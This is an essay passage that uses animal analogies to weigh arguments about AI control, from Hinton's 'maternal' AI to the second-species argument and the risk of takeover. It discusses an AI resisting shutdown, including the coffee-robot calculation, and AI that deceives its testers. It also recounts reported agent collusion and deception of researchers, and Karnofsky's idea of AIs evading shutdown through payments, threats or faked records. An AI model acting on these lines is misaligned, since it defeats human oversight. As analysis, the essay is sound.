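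Later work suggests that *Toxoplasma gondii*'s effect on rodents is much less specific to cats than it first appeared. Madlaina Boillat and colleagues (2020) found that infected mice were generally less anxious, explored more, and were less wary of other animals as well as cats. Mice with more brain cysts and inflammation changed the most. Other laboratories have found small effects or none, depending on the strain of parasite, the host and the time since infection. The loss of fear may therefore be a side effect of brain inflammation, one that happens to help the parasite. There is little direct evidence, however, that cats in the wild catch infected rodents more often than healthy ones.

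The evidence for effects on people is weaker still. Karen Sugden and colleagues (2016) tested 837 New Zealanders, 28 percent of whom had antibodies to the parasite, and found hardly any link between infection and mental illness, poor impulse control or personality. Even if the strongest claims about rats were right, the parasite would alter only one fear in a fixed way and could not steer a rat toward a particular cat.

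### How a cuckoo chick gets fed

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds such as reed warblers. Soon after hatching, while it is still naked and blind, the chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest with its back. The warblers then feed it until it weighs several times as much as they do. This is a fair example of a less capable party influencing a more capable one, since a newly hatched chick has learned almost nothing, while its hosts have migrated from Africa and built a nest.

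Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble worked out how one cuckoo chick gets as much food from reed warblers as a whole brood of their own. The warblers judge how much food to bring partly from the area of open mouths they see and partly from how fast the chicks call. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, but it calls so fast that it sounds like several warbler chicks. In an experiment published in 1998, the researchers put a single blackbird or thrush chick, about as big as a cuckoo chick, in a warbler nest. The warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, but when the researchers played cuckoo calls beside the nest, the warblers brought as much.

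The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, which lives in Japan, does the same thing by sight. It has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing that looks like another open mouth. Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda (2005) found that the hosts sometimes try to put food into the patch.

Warblers often throw out odd-looking eggs but not odd-looking chicks. Arnon Lotem suggested in 1993 that this is because learning to recognise chicks would be too risky. If a bird learned what its young look like from its first brood, and that brood was a cuckoo, it would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. Feeding whatever begs in the nest may work better on average. However, Naomi Langmore and colleagues (2003) found that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned nearly two-fifths of the chicks of one cuckoo species.

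The chick exploits its hosts but does not direct them. It can get more food by calling faster, but it cannot get them to move the nest or to stop a crow from eating it. It also depends on a disposition that evolved for the hosts' own young. Species that abandon their eggs, such as sea turtles, have no such disposition, so begging would not get a hatchling fed. The cuckoo catfish of Lake Tanganyika also relies on its hosts' parental care, as it exploits cichlids that carry their young in their mouths.

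### The wasp and the cockroach

The jewel wasp comes closer to directing its victim. It first stings an American cockroach in the thorax, which paralyses the front legs for a few minutes. While the legs are paralysed, it stings the cockroach through the neck and injects venom into the brain and a nerve centre just below it. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour and then no longer starts walking on its own. The wasp leads it by an antenna to a burrow, lays an egg on its leg and blocks the entrance, and the larva that hatches eats the cockroach alive.

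Ram Gal and Frederic Libersat (2008) found that the wasp's venom reduces the cockroach's drive to start walking but not its ability to walk. Stung cockroaches needed a much stronger shock before they would move, but then walked fairly normally. The wasp can therefore lead a cockroach that is too heavy for it to carry easily. If no larva eats it, the cockroach usually recovers within about a week.

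The jewel wasp directs the cockroach for a few minutes by choosing the burrow it goes to. But this case does little to refute Hinton, because there is no good evidence that a jewel wasp is less intelligent than a cockroach. The wasp also uses force to control the cockroach, stinging it in the brain.

The honeyguide is a better counterexample, since it is much less intelligent than the people who follow it and leads them to a place it chooses. But they follow because they want honey, and would stop if the bird led them to anything else. Greater intelligence does not protect a species from being used in these ways. However, unless the weaker party can get into the other's brain, as the wasp does, it can only get the stronger party to do things that party is already disposed to do.

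### What happens when a baby cries

Human babies influence adults through their cries and their faces. Marc Bornstein and colleagues (2017) recorded 684 mothers of young babies in 11 countries. When a baby started crying, its mother typically picked it up and held it, or talked to it, within seconds. Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) altered photographs of babies to make the faces rounder and the eyes bigger, or the reverse. Students rated the rounder, bigger-eyed faces cuter and said they felt more inclined to look after those babies.

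Hinton gives a broadly similar account of the mechanism in Zhao's interview. He says a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones affect her, that she gets rewards for being nice to the baby, and that she genuinely cares about it.

Experiments on rats show how strongly hormones and rewards can affect care for young. Female rats that have never had young usually avoid pups, but after about a week of constant contact many start to look after them. Mothers do so at once because of hormonal changes around birth. Brandi Mattson and colleagues (2001) let mother rats choose between a chamber they associated with pups and one they associated with cocaine. Eight days after giving birth, most preferred the pup chamber. By the sixteenth day, when the pups were more able to look after themselves, most preferred the cocaine chamber.

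Care of this kind evolved because parents and children share genes. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours helping a relative if

rB > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For a mother and child, r is one half. If looking after a child costs a mother 1 and gives the child 3, the left side is 1.5, so the tendency to help spreads. With an unrelated child, r is zero, and no benefit to the child is large enough.

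Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that even a mother and her baby have slightly different interests, because the baby should demand more than its mother should give. Suppose another month of milk benefits the baby by 3 units but harms the mother's next child by 4. The mother is equally related to both children, so she does better to stop. The baby is only half as closely related to a full sibling as to itself, so it counts the sibling's loss as 2 and does better to keep demanding milk. Babies do protest at weaning, but their mothers still wean them.

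AI shares no genes with people, so nothing like Hamilton's rule would make it care about them. Hinton's proposal could still work, because designers can choose what to reward and evolution could not. Adoptive parents also show that once a disposition to care exists, it can extend to unrelated children. LeCun notes in a reply to Hinton, included in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, that people and many other animals also protect helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. But this kind of care is much less reliable, since people bottle-feed orphaned lambs but also eat lamb.

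### How much a baby controls

A baby determines when its parents get up at night, but they decide nearly everything else, including what it eats, where it lives and whether it gets a vaccination that makes it scream. It cannot say what it wants when it cries, so they have to guess. In terms of the three relations, a baby unintentionally exploits its parents' disposition to care for it and directs them very little. It looks more powerful than it is because its parents' goals mostly match its needs.

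Hinton also used a parent and child to make the opposite point in the same speech. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’* (Shibu, 2025) reports his warning that AI could control people as easily as an adult gets a three-year-old to do something by promising candy. The mother who cares for a baby still cares for the child at three, but she also manages the child's behavior. If she is the model for AI, people should expect to be both looked after and managed.

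Hinton seems to accept this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when it had to, but that if it were much smarter than us it would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". His proposal is therefore better understood as a way for people to be safe without being in control. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

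Parents do not always care for their babies. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson (1984) reviewed anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies and found reports of infanticide in 39. The usual reasons were that the baby was ill or deformed, that the man did not think it was his, or that the mother could not raise it in her circumstances. In the United States, about 2,000 children a year die from abuse or neglect, nearly half of them less than a year old. Crying is a baby's main means of influence, but it is also a common trigger for the shaking that kills some babies.

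These cases show that parental care depends on circumstances, not that it is weak, since most parents never do such things. Hinton, however, wants AI's care to be unconditional. His answer to the exceptions is that other AI mothers would restrain a rogue one. Human societies protect children in roughly this way, through relatives, neighbours and social workers. But this works only if most adults care and the dangerous ones cannot overpower them.

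Calling the disposition "maternal" also causes problems. Boran objects that Hinton's metaphor treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women, and that the idea of a maternal instinct is contested. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had proposed that AI researchers study a broader model of care that includes grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. Her model avoids the objection about gender and fits the facts better, since many people who are not mothers look after children well.

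### LeCun's alternative

LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own, "objective-driven AI". In a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he explains that engineers would design a system that could act only to achieve objectives people gave it, within built-in limits. The two main limits would be submission to humans and empathy. There would also be many simpler ones, such as not running people over, and not swinging an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares all of these limits to instincts in animals.

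The two proposals differ on obedience, which LeCun would keep and Hinton would give up. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that even if AI systems become better than scientists at research, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs a PhD student. If engineers got the system's empathy slightly wrong, people could order an obedient system to stop while they fixed it. A system modelled on a mother might refuse for their own good, as a parent ignores a child who objects to medicine.

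Hinton objects that a system much smarter than people would not stay obedient. LeCun answers that it would have no drive to disobey, because engineers would not give it one. The example of the professor and student does not settle this, since students have salaries, careers and laws to think about. LeCun also needs to explain what happens when his two main limits conflict, for example when someone orders the system to hurt another person.

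### Whether anyone could build it or check it

Both proposals require engineers to give the system the right disposition. They can write a rule about kitchen knives and test whether a robot follows it, but care is much harder to specify. A robot nanny trained to reduce crying might learn to feed and comfort the baby, or to sedate it. According to Shibu, Hinton admits that he does not know how to give AI maternal instincts, though he thinks researchers must try.

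In Zhao's interview, Hinton argues that an AI that cared about people would keep that concern even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts because it would be bad for the child. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to any goal. An AI that cared about something slightly different from human welfare would have the same reason to keep that goal, and might resist correction. Hinton may also have become less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in October 2026 he questioned whether a protective disposition could survive in a system that changed its own code.

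It is difficult to check whether an AI cares about people, because one that only wants to pass the test may behave identically during it. Ma reports that Hinton pointed to the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents cooperated with each other and deceived human researchers to hide what they had done. Parents also behave better in front of a social worker, but social workers know a good deal about how parents behave in private, whereas nobody has comparable experience with an AI much more intelligent than people.

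The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that AI could have maternal feelings. As Boran summarises his argument, human care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Machines could at best simulate care, and simulated care might not last if their incentives changed. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but argues that the problem goes beyond biochemistry, because simulated emotions, unlike real care, are often strategic.

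Even if Thagard is right about feelings, the proposal need not fail. Any disposition that reliably made someone get up and feed a hungry baby would keep it alive, whatever that person felt. But feelings are part of the only mechanism known to keep people doing this for years, including at night when nobody is watching and they would rather sleep. Anyone who wanted to do without feelings would need a substitute that works as well under the same conditions.

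## The argument from human dominance to AI dominance

Hinton looks for a way people could live safely under a much more intelligent AI because he expects such an AI to end up in control. Many people who expect this reason by analogy with animals. Their reasoning is the second species argument, which has three premises and a conclusion in this version, adapted from AI Impacts:

1. Humans dominate other animals.
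2. They do so mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
3. AI will surpass humans in those abilities.
4. Therefore, humans will lose control of the future.

The AI Impacts version of the argument also includes the conclusion that the future would lose most of its value. This is a separate claim, because it depends on what AI would do with its control.

The premises could all be true and the conclusion false. Suppose a bakery outsells every other bakery in town mainly because it has the best oven. A newcomer with a better oven may still fail, since the old bakery already has the customers and the shop on the main square. The argument therefore also needs the premise, which most versions leave unstated, that whoever has the greatest cognitive abilities will dominate, at least in the conditions in which people and AI will meet.

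### Versions of the argument

In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never flicked humanity's off switch, although they had reasons to. He answers that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better. Neanderthals are an awkward example, since their brains were as large as ours and nobody knows whether a cognitive difference explains their disappearance. The comparison with chimpanzees is also imperfect, because people build the computers that AI runs on and chimpanzees never had similar control over humans.

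The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy alongside much more intelligent machines. Campanella (2024) retells it as the story of an ape lineage that accidentally produced a physically weaker but cleverer species, which then marginalised its relatives, and adds that people risk doing the same thing by design. But unlike the gorillas' ancestors, designers can choose what to reward, what to test and whether to build the machines at all.

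Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, named the argument and stated it more specifically than most. He argues that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and that AI will eventually do better at the kinds of task that keep humans in control. If AI also doesn't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species". The four-line version leaves out this condition about motive.

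The philosopher Carlsmith (2024) argues from a single premise, that advanced AI would be like a second species "more powerful than humans", to the conclusion "That's scary." He says the argument is "very far from airtight logic". By starting from power, he avoids the doubtful step from intelligence to power, but his premise assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the most extreme conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and treat it as the source of human power. Including steering in the definition brings back the circularity problem, because a machine that steers the world better than people do is already close to getting its way. The main question is then whether anyone will build such a machine, which the comparison with animals does little to answer.

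### Whether cognition put humans on top

The claim that humans dominate other species holds for mammoths and lions, but much less for rats and bacteria, which breed fast enough to evolve defences against what people invent. People breed slowly, as mammoths did. A human generation lasts about 25 years, so people could not evolve defences against an opponent that changed its methods every month. They would have to invent them, which mammoths could not do.

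The claim that humans dominate because of their cognitive abilities is harder to defend. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them. AI Impacts also objects that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, since a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but does not dominate people. Ngo's wording avoids this objection, because arithmetic is only a small part of running a society.

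*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* starts from the fact that the human case is a sample of one. If smarter animals generally dominated less smart ones, chimpanzees should dominate leopards, but they don't. The paper therefore suggests that humans are dominant because they differ from all other animals in kind, not because they are higher on the same scale. A similar divide might separate AI from people, but the paper treats this as an open question and finds no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident of it.

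What the human case implies about AI depends on which explanation of it is right.

| If humans dominate because | then smarter AI would dominate people |
|---|---|
| the smarter species usually wins | in most cases |
| humans crossed a threshold that other animals did not | only if AI crossed another one that people had not |
| humans accumulate knowledge and act in large groups | if it accumulated knowledge faster and acted in larger groups |
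| humans have better weapons | if it gained control of better weapons |

The contests between wild species count against the explanation in the first row. One could reply that none of those animals was intelligent enough for knowledge to accumulate, so those contests are not evidence about the effects of intelligence above that level. That may be right, but it leaves only humans as evidence, and they have never met a more intelligent species.

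Humans have, however, met other humans with different technology, as when Europeans conquered the Americas. This supports the last two rows, which are bad news for people if AI ends up with the better technology, but it doesn't support the idea that intelligence wins by itself.

### Whether AI could repeat the human leap

Magnus Vinding gives the fullest defence of the threshold explanation in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He argues that humans made two changes that can happen only once, from having no symbolic language to having one, and from having no cumulative technology to having a great deal of it. He calls these zero-to-one differences. People can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent being could improve the prediction only slightly and could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

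Vinding concludes that people will understand AI better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot understand anything abstract. People can understand abstractions, and their sciences of mind and computation also apply to machines.

He is probably right about this, but understanding an opponent in general terms does not protect anyone from it. American Indians could understand what a gun did soon after they first saw one, and a chess player who knows exactly how a program works will still lose to it.

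Vinding himself uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide and that there is less room above it than people think. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, an early beginner has about 300 points. The highest human rating ever is 2882, and estimates for a perfect player are around 3600. The best human is therefore about 2600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below a perfect player.

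However, a gap of 700 points means that the weaker player scores only about 1.5 percent, equivalent to three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. A beginner would do only slightly worse against the perfect player. If any real-world contest works like chess, the small amount of room above the best human is enough for a perfect player to beat that human almost every time. Most contests do not work like chess, since luck matters more and the two sides seldom start with equal resources.

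Vinding's other conclusion is more damaging to some forms of the argument. If human power grew out of networks of people, books and tools over thousands of years, we should not expect a sudden improvement in one machine's "brain" to produce a comparable jump in power. He thinks the comparison with chimpanzees makes people overestimate the chance that a single AI will suddenly become much more powerful than everyone else, though he does not claim that AI is safe.

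The best reply accepts his history and argues that AI could do the same things much faster. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* point out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while a trained AI can be copied in minutes. Results that take decades to spread from one research field to another could reach every copy at once. One commenter imagines waking up only one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual, and thinks the developments would be overwhelming within a few waking days. People would be in roughly that position beside AI that worked 30 times as fast.

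Speed helps less when the work involves waiting. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast the researchers think. Another commenter notes that language models owe much of their ability to the internet, and that a model trained in 1950, even with enough computing power, would have had much less to learn from. AI has inherited human culture much as Amundsen learned from the Inuit, but mostly through text. Franklin's ships carried a large library, but it did not contain what his men needed to know. To learn unwritten skills, AI would need teachers or practice of its own.

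### Whether AI will surpass people

There is no obvious reason for cognitive ability to stop at the human level. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists limits on the human brain, including its number of cells, energy supply and signal speed. Data centres can exceed the brain on all three.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI can far outperform people at chess. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they repeat their prediction that it will not do so at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think trained teams with simple software already come close to the best possible forecasts, because the remaining error is due to chance.

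Scott Alexander, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, agrees that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason for the limit to be at the current human level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 will usually be worse than the best in a city of a million. Forecasting has also improved since the 1980s, as researchers learned to identify unusually good forecasters and combine their predictions. Anyone who had said at an earlier stage that forecasting had reached its limit would have been wrong.

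AI would not need to beat people at everything to dominate them, just as human hunters killed deer without outrunning them. The question is whether AI will surpass people in the abilities that give people power. Evidence from apes and children suggests that these include learning from others and cooperating, as well as solving problems.

AI has surpassed the best people in parts of mathematics. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and shapes. In forecasting, language models beat the median member of the public but not yet the best human forecasters.

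Humans got ahead by improving on what others knew. A model would be bad at this if it could not tell when someone else had done better. Mathematics may suit AI unusually well because anyone with the training can check a proof step by step, while the quality of a business plan is harder to judge.

The third premise is therefore true of some important abilities but not yet of others. The models are improving so fast that it would be rash to assume their remaining weaknesses will last long.

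### Whether intelligence brings power

In a May 2026 essay, Patel argues that people confuse intelligence with power, and that the two are only loosely connected among humans. Physicists do not run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the government he heads, and this has little to do with his skill at abstract puzzles. In Patel's view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together.

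He thinks that games such as Go mislead us because their designers made them to reward little besides strategic reasoning. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that in Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas most real interactions are repeated and can benefit both sides. In some real conflicts, a side can even gain by giving up its freedom to think. During the Cold War, strategists argued for automatic retaliation because an enemy might doubt that a rational leader would strike back when doing so could no longer help.

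One of Patel's readers asks in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence could matter a great deal to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Similarly, if every applicant for a job has to be able to drive, driving skill may not predict who gets it, but nobody who can't drive will get it.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Trevithick died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that average IQ is strongly related to how well a nation does, while an individual's IQ is only modestly related to income. This evidence is weak, because national IQ figures are often unreliable and wealth pays for the schooling and health that raise test scores. The British example is stronger evidence, though coal, colonies and a navy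 also helped.

Patel's objection leaves much of the argument's conclusion in place, because he does not expect people to stay dominant either. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI having to scheme or outthink humanity. If an automated firm can do for 60 dollars what a firm staffed by people does for 100, customers will move to it even if no one involved wants people to lose power.

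Software can also gain authority without anyone voting for it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems that screen borrowers or moderate what people post are in effect making the decisions, even where humans formally have the last word. For example, a loan officer who approves whatever the scoring system recommends is no longer judging the applications. But the bank chose that system and can replace it, so the bank still has most of the power.

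### Whether people with AI would stay ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they argue that what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and that we should ask how technology has changed humanity's power. They attribute humans' special abilities to mastery of tools rather than biology. They see AI as another such tool, so better AI will often make people more capable too. In their view, a fair comparison would compare AI with people who use AI.

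This account of the past fits the evidence on the human rise well, since people became far more dangerous to mammoths and whales without any noticeable change in human brains. It is less convincing as a forecast. If we always count the AI as part of the human team, the team can never fall behind the AI. A better test is whether the team does worse without the human. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a strong player working with a program could beat a program alone. Today the human adds almost nothing, and the team usually does worse if the human overrules the program.

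Unlike spears, AI agents can use other tools and already write and run software, so skill with tools is no longer an advantage that only people have.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in the laws and organisations that control what it may do, and that it cannot remove these limits by improving its own design. A brilliant program has no control over the electricity supply if nobody gives it access to a power station. This argument works as long as the limits stay in place. Alexander answers that the most aggressive users, not the most careful, decide how fast AI spreads. He cites a survey in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without their hospitals having planned it.

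Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that it makes sense to rank species or machines by intelligence. Alexander disagrees, and refers to a parody paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human, since it is unclear whether a long thin snake is bigger than a person. His point is that some comparisons are clear even when others are not, since a jumbo jet is bigger than a person and Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew.

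Alexander is right that large differences are real even when small ones are hard to define, but a clear ranking is not enough to predict who wins. Weight is easy to measure and predicts the outcome of fights between closely related birds very well. It predicts little about fights between birds with very different bodies, and people and AI differ far more than any two birds do.

### Whether numbers would be enough

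In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without superior intelligence, since systems no more capable than people could do so if they outnumbered humans, had more resources and worked together. He sets aside the question of why they would want to.

His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The computation used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

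Karnofsky estimates that there would be several hundred million copies of the first human-level system, which he assumes for the example would appear around 2036. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and pay for more computers. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack our civilisation using only the internet.

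The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. Recent models often reason at length before they answer, which takes much more computation. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much, the same budget would run about 300,000 copies, which is closer in size to a very large company than to a country. They might still be dangerous, but they could not win by numbers alone.

People could also switch off the computers. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably get around this, for instance by using payments or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or by faking records of their activity. He expects AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks on a government. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that this leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of real events. Rival governments would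 be watching each other's data centres closely, and they would have many chances to detect a plan that requires thousands of steps to go unnoticed.

The assumption that the AIs would cooperate may also be wrong. Two copies of one model may have the same abilities and still work against each other. For example, a copy negotiating the lowest price for a buyer has no reason to help the copy that represents the seller.

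Even so, AI agents can cooperate against people's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face that Hinton pointed to. Agents working for one company on one task also have more in common than agents working for competing clients.

Karnofsky's argument relies on numbers and resources, so it is easier to compare with the animal cases than arguments about genius are. Ten wolves can take an elk carcass from a cougar, even though the cougar is the better hunter. But the wolves are already at the carcass, whereas AI would have to turn work done on computers into control of physical things.

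### Whether AI would want control

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador deny that an intelligent machine would try to take over. In their Scientific American article *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, they argue that intelligence is only a means of reaching goals and does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. People connect intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so it need not have a survival instinct.

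LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. They conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

These examples concern rank within a species, which is different from one species dominating another. The people who hunted mammoths to extinction presumably wanted meat, not to rule over mammoths. Farmers who clear a forest may have nothing against the animals in it. Cyanobacteria caused a mass extinction even though they have no desires. A species can dominate others completely as a by-product of what it does, so an AI with no urge to dominate could still be dangerous.

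The usual reply to LeCun and Zador is that control helps with almost any goal, so an agent may seek it without valuing it for its own sake. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

The strength of a robot's reason to disable its off switch depends on its chances of success. Suppose its only goal is to fetch the coffee, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it does nothing, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. If it tries to disable the switch, there is some chance q that people will notice and stop it for good, so it succeeds with probability 1 − q. Tampering therefore improves its chances only if q is below 10 percent. A robot that expects to get caught half the time should leave the switch alone,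 while one with the same goal that is capable enough to bring q below 10 percent should disable it. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore limited evidence about what a stronger version would do.

The calculation also shows how designers could weaken the motive. The robot tampers because nothing matters to it except coffee. If it also cared enough about not deceiving people, or did not mind leaving a task unfinished, it would no longer have reason to tamper. Control is useful for almost any goal, but an agent with several goals may find that seizing control harms some of them more than it helps the others. For example, most people never try to take control of their neighbours' bank accounts, even though they would find the money useful.

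Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes in a passage quoted by AI Impacts that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one of them can be. This is true, but it applies to AI only if AI wants dominance itself. If AI wants something else, the two sides may be able to make a deal or keep out of each other's way, as most species do most of the time. Hunters killed mammoths mostly because they needed food, so this possibility is more reassuring if AI needs little of what people need.

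### A repaired version

The objections suggest a version of the argument that relies less on intelligence and states its assumptions more openly:

1. A party usually dominates its rivals if it accumulates knowledge faster, acts together in larger numbers and can turn these advantages into force or control of resources.
2. AI systems will accumulate knowledge faster and act together in larger numbers than people, including people who use AI as a tool.
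3. They will gain enough control over computers, money, machines or human helpers to make use of this.
4. Many of them will have goals that conflict with what people want, and will cooperate with each other against people.
5. People will not stop them in time.
6. Therefore, humans will lose control of the future.

The elephant and the moth do not refute this version of the argument, since an elephant does not accumulate knowledge. Vinding's objection does not refute it either, because AI would only have to do what people already do, but faster and in greater numbers, without making a new leap. The argument also does not require a single AI that outthinks everyone.

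It needs more premises to do this, and small differences in confidence about each one can produce a large difference about the conclusion. Someone who thought each of the five had a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all five at 59 percent. Someone who gave each a 50 percent chance would put it at 3 percent. These numbers only illustrate how two reasonable people could disagree so much. They also leave out other routes to the same conclusion, such as Patel's automated firms, which could push people aside without any AIs cooperating against them.

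The animal cases mostly support the general statement about dominance, and even that rests heavily on one species. They cannot show whether AI will have goals that conflict with human ones. Ngo argues separately that it will. He thinks training will often reward AI for pursuing goals, that some of these will be larger in scope than intended, and that our tools for shaping them are inadequate because what people want is complicated. This argument concerns how engineers train AI, so its strength does not depend on the animal cases.

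The premise about gaining control of physical resources is probably the easiest to overlook when comparing AI's position with that of humans among animals. Early humans made their own spears and found their own food, whereas today's AI runs on chips, electricity and money that people supply. AI therefore depends on people in a way that early humans never depended on the mammoths they hunted.

The premise that people will not stop AI in time depends partly on whether laws would keep protecting people. Hanson expects AI that has learned to work in the human economy to have values fairly close to ours and to live under much the same rules. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that Hanson takes too much for granted, because laws against killing and robbing people might not hold if AI had most of the hard power. Hume expected rules of justice to fail when one side can no longer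 make the other feel its resentment. People give some legal protection to animals that cannot retaliate, but people wrote those laws and can change them.

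## Who depends on whom between people and AI systems

People supply AI systems with chips and electricity and decide which ones to build and which to withdraw, so AI is in some ways more like livestock than a rival wild species. Some philosophers conclude that AI will probably serve people instead of competing with them. Others expect the dependence to reverse, so that people rely on AI as domestic animals now rely on people.

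### AI as a domestic animal

The comparison with livestock is partly an answer to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI selfish. Selection happens when individuals differ, their copies resemble them, and some leave more copies than others. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems competing in a market meet these conditions, and that selection usually favours individuals that protect themselves and take what they can.

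Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many meek animals. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from mating, so aggression towards people was a disadvantage. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to train, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 outcompeting other models in the wild. Because most customers want systems that are helpful and harmless, those traits are an advantage.

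The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that AI could become more submissive than any animal. After thousands of years of breeding, cattle and pigs still have an instinct for self-preservation and kick when they are in distress. Boudry's model for AI is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and recommends its own best cuts. He writes that an AI should never resist being switched off or reprogrammed.

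AI has no wild ancestors whose instincts developers must overcome, which seems to help Boudry's case. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and get their way, and this writing may be AI's closest equivalent to a wild ancestor.

Boudry's test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. By that test, AI is more domesticated than the house cat, which usually picks its own mates. AI also passes Lord and colleagues' test, because it cannot sustain itself outside places that people create. But an animal can depend on people without obeying them, as cats do. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could select the most lethal systems, much as people bred dogs to fight.

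### Whether people can breed something cleverer than themselves

The NESS (2026), a science blog, points out that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than humans. Horses and elephants obey their riders despite being much stronger, so domestication is good evidence that people can control something stronger than themselves, but it offers no evidence about whether they can control something more intelligent.

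Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024), in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, recommend riding as a model for working with AI. A horse may make some decisions, especially when it senses danger, but the rider holds the reins and takes responsibility. This works partly because the rider can make and revise plans that the horse cannot understand. If an AI planned better than its user, the user might still be able to overrule it, but would have more trouble knowing when to do so.

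In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control AI's reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them. They think even the breeder scenario could go wrong. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour, which did not affect who was in control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control animals because they have more of it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping.

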